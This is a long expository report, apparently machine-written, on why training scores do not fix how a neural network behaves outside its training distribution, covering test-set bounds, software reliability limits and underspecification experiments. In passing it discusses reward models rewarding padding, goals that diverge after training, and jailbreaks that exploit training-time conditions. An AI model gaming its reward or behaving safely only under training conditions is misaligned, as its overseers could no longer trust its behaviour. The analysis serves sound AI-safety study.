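# Why trial-and-error training gives no guarantee of how a learned model behaves in novel situations

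## How training by trial and error works, and the argument in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Nobody writes the rules for doing this. Developers start with more or less random numbers, run the network on sampled inputs, score the outputs, and shift the numbers slightly towards whatever would have scored better. They repeat this until the scores stop improving. Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are trained by trial and error in this way. The scores measure performance on the sampled inputs, but people then use the network on other inputs. This report examines what good scores on the sampled inputs establish about how the network will behave on the others.

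### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

The adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*, or weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review article *Deep learning*, compare them to knobs that together determine which output the network gives for each input. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units, which are arranged in layers. In an image network, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such features develop through training, without a programmer specifying them.

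The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is half the squared difference between the output y and the target t, ½(y − t)². The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually works from a few examples at a time, which takes little compute but gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole data set, so the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

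One step is easy to do by hand. Take a model with two yes/no inputs, A and B, each either 1 or 0, and three parameters:

y = w₁·A + w₂·B + w₃·A·B

Suppose all three parameters start at 0 and the model receives the input (1,1) with the target 1. The output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Each parameter is multiplied by 1 on this input, so the gradient for each is y − t = −1, and raising any of them would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter rises to 0.1, which changes the output to 0.3 and the loss to 0.245. With more steps, the output gets arbitrarily close to 1. Calculating these steps involves the inside of the model, because it requires working out how each parameter affects the output. But the steps are calculated only to improve the score of the output on this input.

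### Rewards are scores on outputs too

That example is *supervised learning*, in which someone supplies the right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts without being given the right answer and then receives a number, the *reward*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this reward may be delayed, infrequent or noisy.

REINFORCE, a basic recipe for learning from rewards, shows how close the two methods are. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, G for the total reward that followed, η for the step size and θ for the parameters. The update is

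θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

where the last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. If G is positive, the step makes the sampled behaviour more likely, and otherwise less, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it; *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates the positive case with a return of +1. To put numbers on it, suppose a model picks between two actions with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the choice through the standard logistic curve. It picks the first action and the return is +1. With a step size of 1, the probability of that action goes from 0.5 to about 0.62. A return of −1 would have taken it down to about 0.38. The formula has no term for how the model arrived at the action.

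The resemblance is even closer for language models. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning there as mostly like supervised learning, except that the model being trained writes the example answers itself. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a correct answer produces the same update as if a human had written it, and a wrong answer produces no update.

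*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by trial and error. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, which the model had to write in a fixed format. For code, a program ran the model's answer against test cases. Responses that put their reasoning between the required tags earned a further reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. This scheme gives the same accuracy reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess that end in the same number. Developers can also grade the written reasoning, but that still grades only the model's output.

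When no program can check an answer, developers often train a second network, a reward model, on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The reward model's scores can drift from what the annotators cared about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which annotators prefer longer answers because the short ones leave out important caveats. The reward model may then learn that length predicts preference, and the model trained on its scores gets high scores for padding.

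In supervised learning, the data set is fixed in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning, the model's actions help determine which situations it is trained on next. Both methods still select parameters by scoring the model's outputs.

### Behaviour, mechanism and the distribution behind the scores

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the training inputs come from. For a network that reads medical scans, it reflects the patients and machines of the hospitals that supplied the scans. A *held-out test* scores the trained network on inputs from the same distribution that were not used in training, so a network that has merely memorised its examples will score poorly. Relying on this test assumes that the inputs in use will also come from that distribution. Zhao calls this assumption a contract and lists some ordinary ways in which deployment breaks it, such as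 when the medical model moves to another hospital, a vision system gets a new camera, or a language model encounters new laws and tools. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training or testing and the distribution in use. An input is *out-of-distribution* if the training distribution gives it little or no probability.

A model's *behaviour* is the outputs it gives for its inputs, however it computes them. Its *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces those outputs. Scores measure behaviour, and only on the inputs scored. A *guarantee* is a statement about future behaviour that follows from stated assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

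### Two features and four rules

The smallest example of the difficulty uses the same two yes/no features. The training data contain only the inputs (0,0), labeled 0, and (1,1), labeled 1. A rule that fits these data can output either 0 or 1 for each of the other two possible inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), so four rules fit.

| Rule | (0,0), in training | (1,1), in training | (1,0), never seen | (0,1), never seen |
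|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rules get a perfect score in training and on a held-out test from the same distribution, because both contain only (0,0) and (1,1). But any two of the rules disagree on at least one of the inputs that never came up.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the practical example of a vision model that has learned to recognise insects in natural photographs but may fail on unusual backgrounds, because insects and foliage appeared together in its training pictures. Let A stand for "there is an insect" and B for "there are leaves". The designer wants rule A. Given a beetle on a kitchen table (1,0), the rules "B" and "A and B" both miss it. Given a hedge with no insects (0,1), the rules "B" and "A or B" both wrongly detect one. A labelled photograph of the beetle on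 the table would eliminate "B" and "A and B". A labelled photograph of the hedge would also be needed to eliminate "A or B" and leave only rule A.

The three-parameter model above can represent all four rules exactly. Rule A is the setting (1, 0, 0), rule B is (0, 1, 0), "A and B" is (0, 0, 1) and "A or B" is (1, 1, −1). In every case the parameters add up to 1, and the loss on the training data depends only on that sum. Once the sum reaches 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so training stops changing the parameters, whichever rule they represent.

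So the outcome depends on where the parameters start. From (0, 0, 0), gradient descent ends at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If we count any output above one half as a yes, this model behaves like "A and B". From (0.6, 0, 0) it ends near (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), which behaves like rule A, and from (0.6, 0.6, 0) it ends near (0.53, 0.53, −0.07), which behaves like "A or B". The data and the final loss are the same each time. Parameters can also differ without any difference in behaviour, as with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (0, 0, 1), which give identical yes/no answers on all four inputs.

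### The argument

The general argument has four premises.

1. Training selects on scores for sampled inputs.
2. More than one mechanism earns the same score on those inputs.
3. Some of these mechanisms behave differently on other inputs.
4. Use will bring such inputs.

Therefore the score alone does not fix how the model behaves in use.

Premise 1 describes the method, and the update formulas above confirm it for both supervised and reinforcement learning. Premises 2 and 3 are plainly true of the toy example but need evidence for real networks. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make both claims in *You Are What You Eat*. They say that many parameter settings can reach an equally low loss, and that some of these may solve the problem in qualitatively different ways and so generalise differently. This is called *underspecification*. With real data there are vastly more than four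 candidates. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the corresponding point that two different goals can lead a system to behave the same way throughout training but differently elsewhere.

Premise 4 is the one that depends on the world. It requires that the model receive inputs in use for which the surviving mechanisms give different outputs, not merely unfamiliar inputs. If the insect classifier only ever receives pictures with both an insect and leaves, or with neither, the four rules give the same answers and its owner has no reason to care which one it computes. Inputs this limited seem unlikely for systems in wide use. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, assume that language models will encounter various distribution shifts, though they accept that standard training shapes behaviour fairly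 reliably within the training distribution.

Sceptics also make this argument, not only people who expect machines to become very capable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work on machine intelligence, contains much the same reasoning: training minimises the average loss on a sample, and a low average does not guarantee future performance if the data in deployment come from a different distribution. It also makes a far stronger claim, that no one can ever adequately sample the situations human intelligence creates, but the four premises do not depend on that claim.

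### What the conclusion leaves open

A trained model can generalise well even if the conclusion is true. One of the four rules in the table is the rule the designer wanted, and gradient descent reaches it from some starting points. *Take Goodhart Seriously* accepts that models often do well on new inputs whose underlying structure resembles that of the old ones, but claims that they will in general misgeneralise once features that used to occur together separate. That claim is empirical and needs observations to support it (there are some surprising ones), because the premises alone give no probability of failure.

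The conclusion also doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence, which is why it includes the word "alone". Anyone who looks at the toy model's three parameters can work out what it will do on (1,0) without trying it. Evidence from other models can help too. Hunter and colleagues trained three language models to show more of one trait, such as power-seeking, and measured how other traits changed. The changes in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with predictions from the other models, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ordering. That is a good deal better than guessing but well short of a guarantee, and they conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict.

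We can learn from the score that a system works, but not why it works. Consider a cylindrical steam boiler with a radius of 0.5 metres and a steel wall 10 millimetres thick. It has run at a pressure of 10 bar every day for a year. From that record we can expect it to hold at 10 bar tomorrow, but we can't tell whether it would hold at 40 bar. An engineer can work that out, because the stress around a thin wall is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. At 10 bar the stress is 50 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at roughly 250 megapascals, so the engineer can put the limit near 50 bar, even though nobody has run this boiler at that pressure. The calculation assumes sound welds, no corrosion and steel of the stated strength, but these assumptions are explicit, so an inspector can check each one.

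Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also draw on the history of steam power, which began with practical tinkering. As engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents followed, the British and French governments investigated, and safety came to require the theory of thermodynamics. The same paper concedes that machine learning has reached its present abilities with essentially no theory connecting a network's structure to how it generalises, so experiment may continue to be enough. The steam engine analogy doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that a technology can work well for a long time under normal conditions and still fail outside them. No counterpart to the boiler formula exists yet for large neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to formalise explanations of network behaviour that could be used to identify when a novel input may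 lead to anomalous behaviour.

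## What success on a held-out test proves

A pass on a held-out test supports a guarantee about how often a model will be wrong, but it doesn't reveal which of the four insect rules the model has learned. The guarantee's proof is a few lines long and shows where each assumption is needed.

### The bound for a fixed model

Let e be a model's true error rate, the probability that it gives a wrong output on a random input from some distribution. Suppose we test the model on n inputs drawn independently from that distribution, and it gets a fraction ê of them wrong. How far could e exceed ê?

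Write Xᵢ for the result on test input i, with 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Each Xᵢ has mean e, so each difference e − Xᵢ has mean zero. The true error exceeds the measured error by ε or more exactly when these n differences add up to at least nε. Markov's inequality holds that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. Applied to the exponential of the sum, with any positive number λ, it gives

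P(e − ê ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ Σ(e − Xᵢ))]

Because the test inputs are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n expectations, one per input. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved that each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), provided that the variable has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−λnε + nλ²/8). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's bound:

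P(e − ê ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 20 / 2n), which is about 0.012 when n = 10,000. If a model gets 2% of 10,000 test inputs wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3.2%. The 95% refers to the random choice of test set, since at most one test set in twenty would give an error rate below the true one by more than the margin. Hoeffding's bound covers every possible error rate, so it is somewhat loose for small ones. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution lowers the limit in this example to about 2.25%. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommended that people who publish classification results switch to reporting a test set bound.

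The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, the training method or anything else about the model's internals. If four assumptions hold, it works equally well whether the model's mechanism is sound or absurd.

The definition of e depends on the distribution that supplied the test inputs, so the bound applies to a model in use only if its inputs come from that same distribution. In the insect example, all four rules have a true error rate of zero on that distribution, and the bound is correct for each of them.

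Independence allows the expectation to split into a product. Ten thousand frames from one video are not ten thousand independent inputs.

The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If its developers adjust it based on those results, the results on different inputs are no longer independent, because they all influenced the model, and the product step fails. Finally, the score must be correct and stay within a known range. If the score is the cost of an error, ranging from $0 to $1 million, the margin of 0.012 becomes about $12,000 on the average cost per input.

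### Choosing the model from the same data

Developers often test many models and keep the best. Suppose they test 1,000 models on the same n = 10,000 inputs. The chance that at least one model gets a misleadingly high score is at most the sum of the chances for each model, so keeping the same overall confidence requires making the chance allowed for each model 1,000 times smaller. This increases the margin only modestly, to √(ln 20,000 / 2n), or about 0.022.

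Training selects in the same way, but from a far larger set of candidates. It picks parameters because they do well on the training data, so a low training error is weak evidence that the model will do well on new data. A network can reach zero training error by memorising its examples. Learning theorists deal with this by proving bounds that hold for every model in a class at once, and therefore for whichever one training returns, an approach called *uniform convergence*. A guarantee that the chosen model has a small error with high probability is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

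For a class of |H| models and N training examples, the margin is √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2N), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a network with 11.7 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each and trained on 50,000 images, the logarithm of the number of possible settings, ln|H|, is about 260 million, so the margin is about 51. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless, or *vacuous*. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require about 13 billion images.

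A bound can use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way, instead of the number of models. This makes infinite classes manageable but is of limited help for neural networks, because Zhao notes that worst-case bounds of this type grow at least as fast as the number of parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise attributes the vacuous bounds for language models largely to their size.

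In PAC-Bayes bounds, the penalty depends on how far training moves from a prior, rather than on the size of the class. The analyst sets this prior before seeing the data by assigning a probability to each possible model. A model with a short description gets a high prior probability and a small penalty. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) counts these bounds among the tightest known for classifiers that use a randomly chosen model, but describes them as often loose in practice.

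*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this approach to give the first useful bounds for billion-parameter language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The penalty depends on how many bits it takes to store the change that fine-tuning made to the model. With 10,000 training prompts and many sampled answers to each, a change of 100 bits lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and a change of 1,000 bits lowers it by about 19. To reduce the number of bits, Zhu, Alur and Kang trained an ordinary model, then trained a second model to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers. The second model's changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible, and it kept 84–97% of the first one's performance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured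 accuracy. These guarantees cover the compressed model on prompts from the training distribution, but not environments that change between training and deployment.

Results for image networks have also improved a lot. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid counting parameters. They divide the training data into five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out. They classify each left-out image by the training images closest to it in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds the error of this classifier, its disagreement with the network, and the disagreement between that network and the one trained on all the data.

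For networks trained from scratch, the upper bound on the error was 12.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The smallest gap between the bound and the measured test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.0 percentage points. The proof again requires independent inputs that the relevant network was not trained on. To measure the last disagreement, Göring and colleagues used the standard test images without their labels. With the labels of those 10,000 images, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 1.2 points.

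Bounds for language modelling are weaker still. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures error in bits per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had a measured error of 7.37 bits and a guaranteed maximum of 14.84, while random guessing would score 15.62. That guarantee needed 200,000 calibration examples, and with 32,000 it was worse than guessing. A plain held-out test therefore remains the strongest general source of guarantees about average performance.

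### When a test finds no failures

The goal of a safety test is often zero failures, and that result gives a much tighter bound. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this less than 0.05 are implausible at the 95% level. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 trials, this is 0.0003, about a fortieth of Hoeffding's margin.

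For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand therefore takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing one in ten thousand takes 46,000 (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, but only after licensing. The tests in the original safety assessment were not statistically representative of the demands the reactor would make, so the formula did not apply to them. The assessors agreed that their evidence as a whole supported a failure rate of one in a thousand, not the one in ten thousand originally required.

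Critical systems in civil aircraft must usually meet a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would expect to wait that long for a single failure.

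| Copies on test | 3 × 10⁹ hours, all clean | 10¹⁰ hours, as in Butler and Finelli |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years | 114 years |

One failure is too little evidence to judge a system. To limit the risks of both rejecting a good system and accepting one ten times worse, testers should wait for about three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies of the system under test. These figures assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it varies over a mission, testers need even more data.

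Testing takes less time if a system receives inputs rarely in use and testers can supply them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Language models may be closer to this case than flight controls are, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. But someone still has to check whether each answer was correct, which often makes a test slower than real operation.

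### Attempts to get round the testing time

Programmers usually fix the bugs they find during testing, so failures become rarer. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to estimate how reliable the program is now. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 as its first bugs were fixed. According to the fitted curve, reaching their target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ would require removing 23 bugs, and testing would take about 340,000 years to reveal the last one. Across six such programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates rely on the generous assumption that the curve still holds so far beyond the data.

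Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why further testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In their example, a command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. Testing for nearly twelve times as long raised the estimate to only 1,054 seconds. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They accept that growth models predict reliability accurately in many cases where the target is modest and the tests resemble real use.

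There is also a risk that the last fix made things worse. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood therefore recommends treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the running time without failure since then. The same caution applies to a neural network after another round of training, because the network in use is no longer the one that passed the earlier test.

Redundancy doesn't remove the need for lengthy testing, because different versions of a program can fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence would predict, partly because some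 inputs are difficult for everybody. Three insect classifiers trained on the same sort of photographs could likewise all miss the beetle on the kitchen table. Measuring the rate of coincident failures directly would take as long as testing a single very reliable system.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe about a system that has not yet failed. Let λ now be the unknown failure rate per hour, and treat all rates as equally likely at first. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability density for λ is t₀·exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this density gives t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and a system needs 10⁹ hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving another 10⁹.

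Someone with good reasons for confidence could start from a more favourable belief. But in the paper's example, an observer who saw 1,000 hours without failure could give the system an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had believed almost exactly that before the test. Nearly all of their confidence would come from reasons other than the test, so those reasons need their own scientific basis.

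Very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before use. He cites recent civil aircraft whose service records bore out the claims made for them in advance, but also the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, where equally competent engineers were wrong. Much of this argument applies unchanged to neural networks, because it considers only a system's inputs and outputs. Methods for estimating failures too rare to sample try to overcome this limit by using more information than the number of failures.

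### A limit on mistakes without a distribution

Every bound so far has needed a probability distribution, but online learning offers a guarantee without one. The inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and an adversary may choose them. The learner predicts each input's label and is then told the correct one.

The *halving algorithm* starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is always correct. For each input, it predicts whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict. When the correct answer arrives, it deletes every rule that was wrong. If the majority was wrong, this removes at least half the list. The correct rule is never deleted, so at least one rule always remains. Halving a list of a million rules 20 times would leave less than one rule, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The algorithm therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however many inputs arrive.

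With the four rules of the insect example, the limit is two mistakes. Suppose "A" is correct and the algorithm is given the beetle on the table (1,0). Two rules predict an insect and two don't. If the algorithm breaks the tie the wrong way, it makes one mistake and deletes "B" and "A and B". The two remaining rules, "A" and "A or B", disagree on the hedge without insects (0,1), so a second unlucky tie-break causes a second mistake and leaves only "A".

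This guarantee holds however the inputs change, but only if the model's list of possible rules includes the correct one and the model learns the correct answer after every prediction. A network whose parameters are fixed after training doesn't meet the second condition, and can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. The algorithm could make ten mistakes in its first hundred inputs, none in the next billion and then another nine, if none of those billion inputs distinguished between the remaining rules. A long run without mistakes is no evidence that they are over, since an adversary can wait before causing more. The bound also counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are, so a limit of nineteen would be excellent for labeling a billion photographs but may be too high for a system that controls a reactor, where even one mistake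 may be too many.

Other methods can sometimes guarantee fewer mistakes than halving. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of rules is the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee. It equals the depth of the largest complete tree of questions in which each answer determines the next question and every path of answers agrees with at least one rule in the class. It never exceeds the halving limit, but it can be far smaller.

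Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that it is infeasible to compute such bounds for the safe behaviour of language models. They treat each possible response as a rule that determines which tokens belong to it, and they count mistakes against the safest response to a forbidden request. The best guaranteed limit on mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Earlier work in complexity theory showed that, under a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, no algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict whether a response will be safe before the model produces it, and add that attackers face the same difficulty,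 which may help protect the model.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A hardness result of this type rules out a fast method that works for every possible class. It doesn't show that the safe responses of an actual language model form one of the hard classes. It also doesn't rule out cruder bounds. The argument assumes a complete table of the safe responses, and anyone with that table can count the responses and get a cruder bound from the halving limit.

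The Littlestone dimension is the maximum number of mistakes that the best possible learner can guarantee when it gets corrections as it goes. For any other learner, it is only a lower limit on the number of mistakes in the worst case. Even an exact value would therefore not give an upper limit on the mistakes of an ordinary language model.

Spelda and Stritecky's experiment adds little. They sent six requests to four models, all built around one question about the complexity result. They took the figure of 13 mistakes from the preferred answer's length in tokens. When a model that had been given the source paper began its response with that exact answer, they counted this as confirming a bound of at least 13 mistakes. So the experiment didn't measure mistakes separately from length. For language models, the lack of a known list of rules and of reliable corrections seems a more serious obstacle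 to mistake bounds than the difficulty of computing the bounds.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Hoeffding's bound and the 3/n rule put an upper limit on how often a model fails on inputs from a distribution. These are *average-case* claims. A *worst-case* claim is that the model fails on no input in some set, or makes at most a stated number of mistakes on any sequence of inputs.

A model with a very good average can still fail many times. If it passes 10,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 0.0003. If people use it 100 million times a day, it could fail up to 30,000 times a day, even if the inputs come from the same distribution as the test.

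An average that is correct for random prompts also gives no protection against somebody who looks for the failures. Suppose a model behaves badly on one prompt in a billion. Testing it with a million random prompts would miss this about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who finds the bad prompt by some other method can send it repeatedly, and the model would fail every time.

Without further assumptions, testing can prove a worst-case claim about a model only if the model succeeds on every input the claim covers, though a single failure is enough to refute it. Testing every input is impossible in practice for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

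## Why the training data leave the mechanism open

According to premises 2 and 3, several mechanisms earn the same score in training, and some of them behave differently on other inputs. We can show by logic alone that there are always rules that fit the data and disagree elsewhere, but we need experiments to find out whether training actually produces different ones.

### From Hume to "saferous"

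In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume argued that past observations never logically imply anything about the next one. Bread has nourished people so far, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's loaf won't. Hume also argued that we can't justify expecting nature to stay regular by pointing out that it has been regular up to now, because that argument assumes the kind of inference it is supposed to justify.

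Two centuries later, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even if the future resembles the past, we still have to decide in what respect. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the second implies that any emerald first examined after the date will be blue.

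The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start from "green" and "blue", so the date is no reason to dismiss the word. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" artificial. Observing emeralds doesn't settle which vocabulary to use.

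Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the same construction to AI safety. They define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in use. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the same procedure could equally count as training for saferous behaviour. For example, E might be that requests arrive in ordinary prose. A model that declines harmful requests in any format would then have the same training record as one that declines them only in ordinary prose. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers out of language models, introduce such a condition.

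The construction can be used against any conclusion from any data, including that bread will nourish us tomorrow. It shows that data alone cannot favour one prediction over another, but it gives no special reason to distrust neural networks and doesn't show which conditions matter in practice.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose every output is yes or no, and k of the possible inputs never came up in training. A rule that fits the data can output either one for each of those k inputs, so 2ᵏ rules fit. The insect example has two unseen inputs, so four rules fit. With ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs. If a model trains on 1,000 of them and gets them all right, 24 remain unseen, and 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit the training data. For any one of the unseen inputs, exactly half of these rules output yes.

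Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with more possible outputs. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another, using arithmetic that wraps round at 19. We observe that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Each of the other 16 inputs has 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations. One is f(x) = x, which most people would guess and which turns 0 into 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which fits because the added product is zero at all three observed inputs. At 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so this function turns 0 into 9.

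Bounds for whole classes of models give no reason to prefer either rule. The obvious guess belongs to the class of functions ax + b, which has 19² = 361 members. Its rival belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. The uniform-convergence margin depends on the class only through its size, so it is the same for both. Learning theory gives a reason to fix a small class in advance, but no way to determine which small class contains a good rule.

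In 1996 David Wolpert gave this counting argument its best-known form, as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. He proved that all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside the training data, provided that every possible target rule gets equal weight and all wrong answers are equally wrong. For yes/no outputs this average is one half, even for a method that always predicts the opposite of what the training data suggest. A method that beats chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others.

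This is consistent with the guarantees from held-out tests. If all target rules were equally likely, a model would almost never pass such a test. Its chance of getting 20 unseen yes/no inputs right would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Somebody could try different rules until one passed, but that rule would still be at chance on everything else. The earlier bound doesn't contradict this, because its margin for the best of a million models on 20 test inputs is 0.65, which is too wide to rule out chance performance. When a network gets 98% of 10,000 fresh inputs right, equal weighting is plainly the wrong assumption for that task. But we can't infer from this success how to weight the rules on inputs that the distribution leaves out.

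Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a version with selection by trial and error. In an infinite population of creatures, each creature computes one fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and all such functions are equally common. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return that number survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, one creature in 6,859 is left. If the fourth day brings a new number, only one in 19 of these survivors will return it, the same fraction as without selection. Selection helps with new inputs only if some functions were more common than others from the start. A learner's tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well is its *inductive bias*. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the starting parameters and the way training updates them.

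### Retraining the same system

Even so, training might produce much the same rule every time. Researchers tested this in 2019 and 2020 by training systems repeatedly and changing little except the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The models were small by current standards, but the experiments test premises 2 and 3 directly.

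*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest study. One of its examples, which needs no neural network, is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. At first almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 1.2 and D is 1 day, and also if β is 0.25 and D is 20 days, so the early curves are the same. But at the peak, about 1.5% of the population is infectious at once in the first case, and about 48% in the second.

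When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D. They had generated the data from the same equations, so the model itself was correct, but early case counts contained too little information to determine the forecast. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

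For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained the network ResNet-50 from scratch 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, and finished training it on ImageNet 30 separate times. They tested every copy on corrupted versions of the standard test photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

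| Test photographs | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
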